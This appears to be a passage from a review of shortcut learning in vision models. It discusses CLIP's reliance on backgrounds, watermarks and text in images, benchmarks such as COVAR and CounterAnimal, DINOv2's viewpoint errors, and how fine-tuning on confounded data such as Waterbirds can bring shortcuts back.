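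*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by hiding groups of related pixels and measuring how CLIP's answer changes. It attributes much of the drop to viewpoint, the animal's size in the image and confusion between similar species. Its own benchmark, COVAR, varies these factors systematically for each category. CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP is less accurate on some natural photographs than on others, but not how much of the difference comes from backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues' cut-and-paste images avoid this problem by putting the same objects on different backgrounds.

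Cues that nobody had planned to test are stronger evidence that shortcuts remain. One is the Chinese watermark that Li and colleagues found, which made even CLIP more accurate on cartons. *From What to How* (2025) describes a broader search of the internal components of CLIP models. The search flags components that contribute unusually strongly to confident predictions of an ImageNet class, and people then inspect what those components respond to. It found more than 220 failures of four kinds: ambiguous words such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", writing in the image, and spurious visual correlations.

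CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling real members of a class from images that merely contained a correlated cue, and larger CLIP models were better still. But CLIP did significantly worse when the class name was ambiguous or the image contained writing. Training on captions may have caused some of these failures. Web captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so reading those words helps a model match images with text, but they are a nuisance when the task is to name the object.

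Training without captions doesn't remove every weakness either. DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, was much less accurate on household products seen from unfamiliar angles. Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, often process those images with a pretrained encoder and can inherit its errors, as in Michalkiewicz and colleagues' dresser example.

### What happens after pretraining?

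Many users fine-tune a pretrained network on a small dataset of their own, which may be strongly confounded. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning. Pretraining on varied web images doesn't add exceptions to the new dataset, so fine-tuning can again favor the shortcut.

Pretraining on ImageNet, a smaller dataset, helps a network recognise the birds in Waterbirds, but after ordinary training on Waterbirds the network still performs poorly on its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues had to retrain the last layer on a small set of images with background labels to make the classifier use the bird instead of the background.
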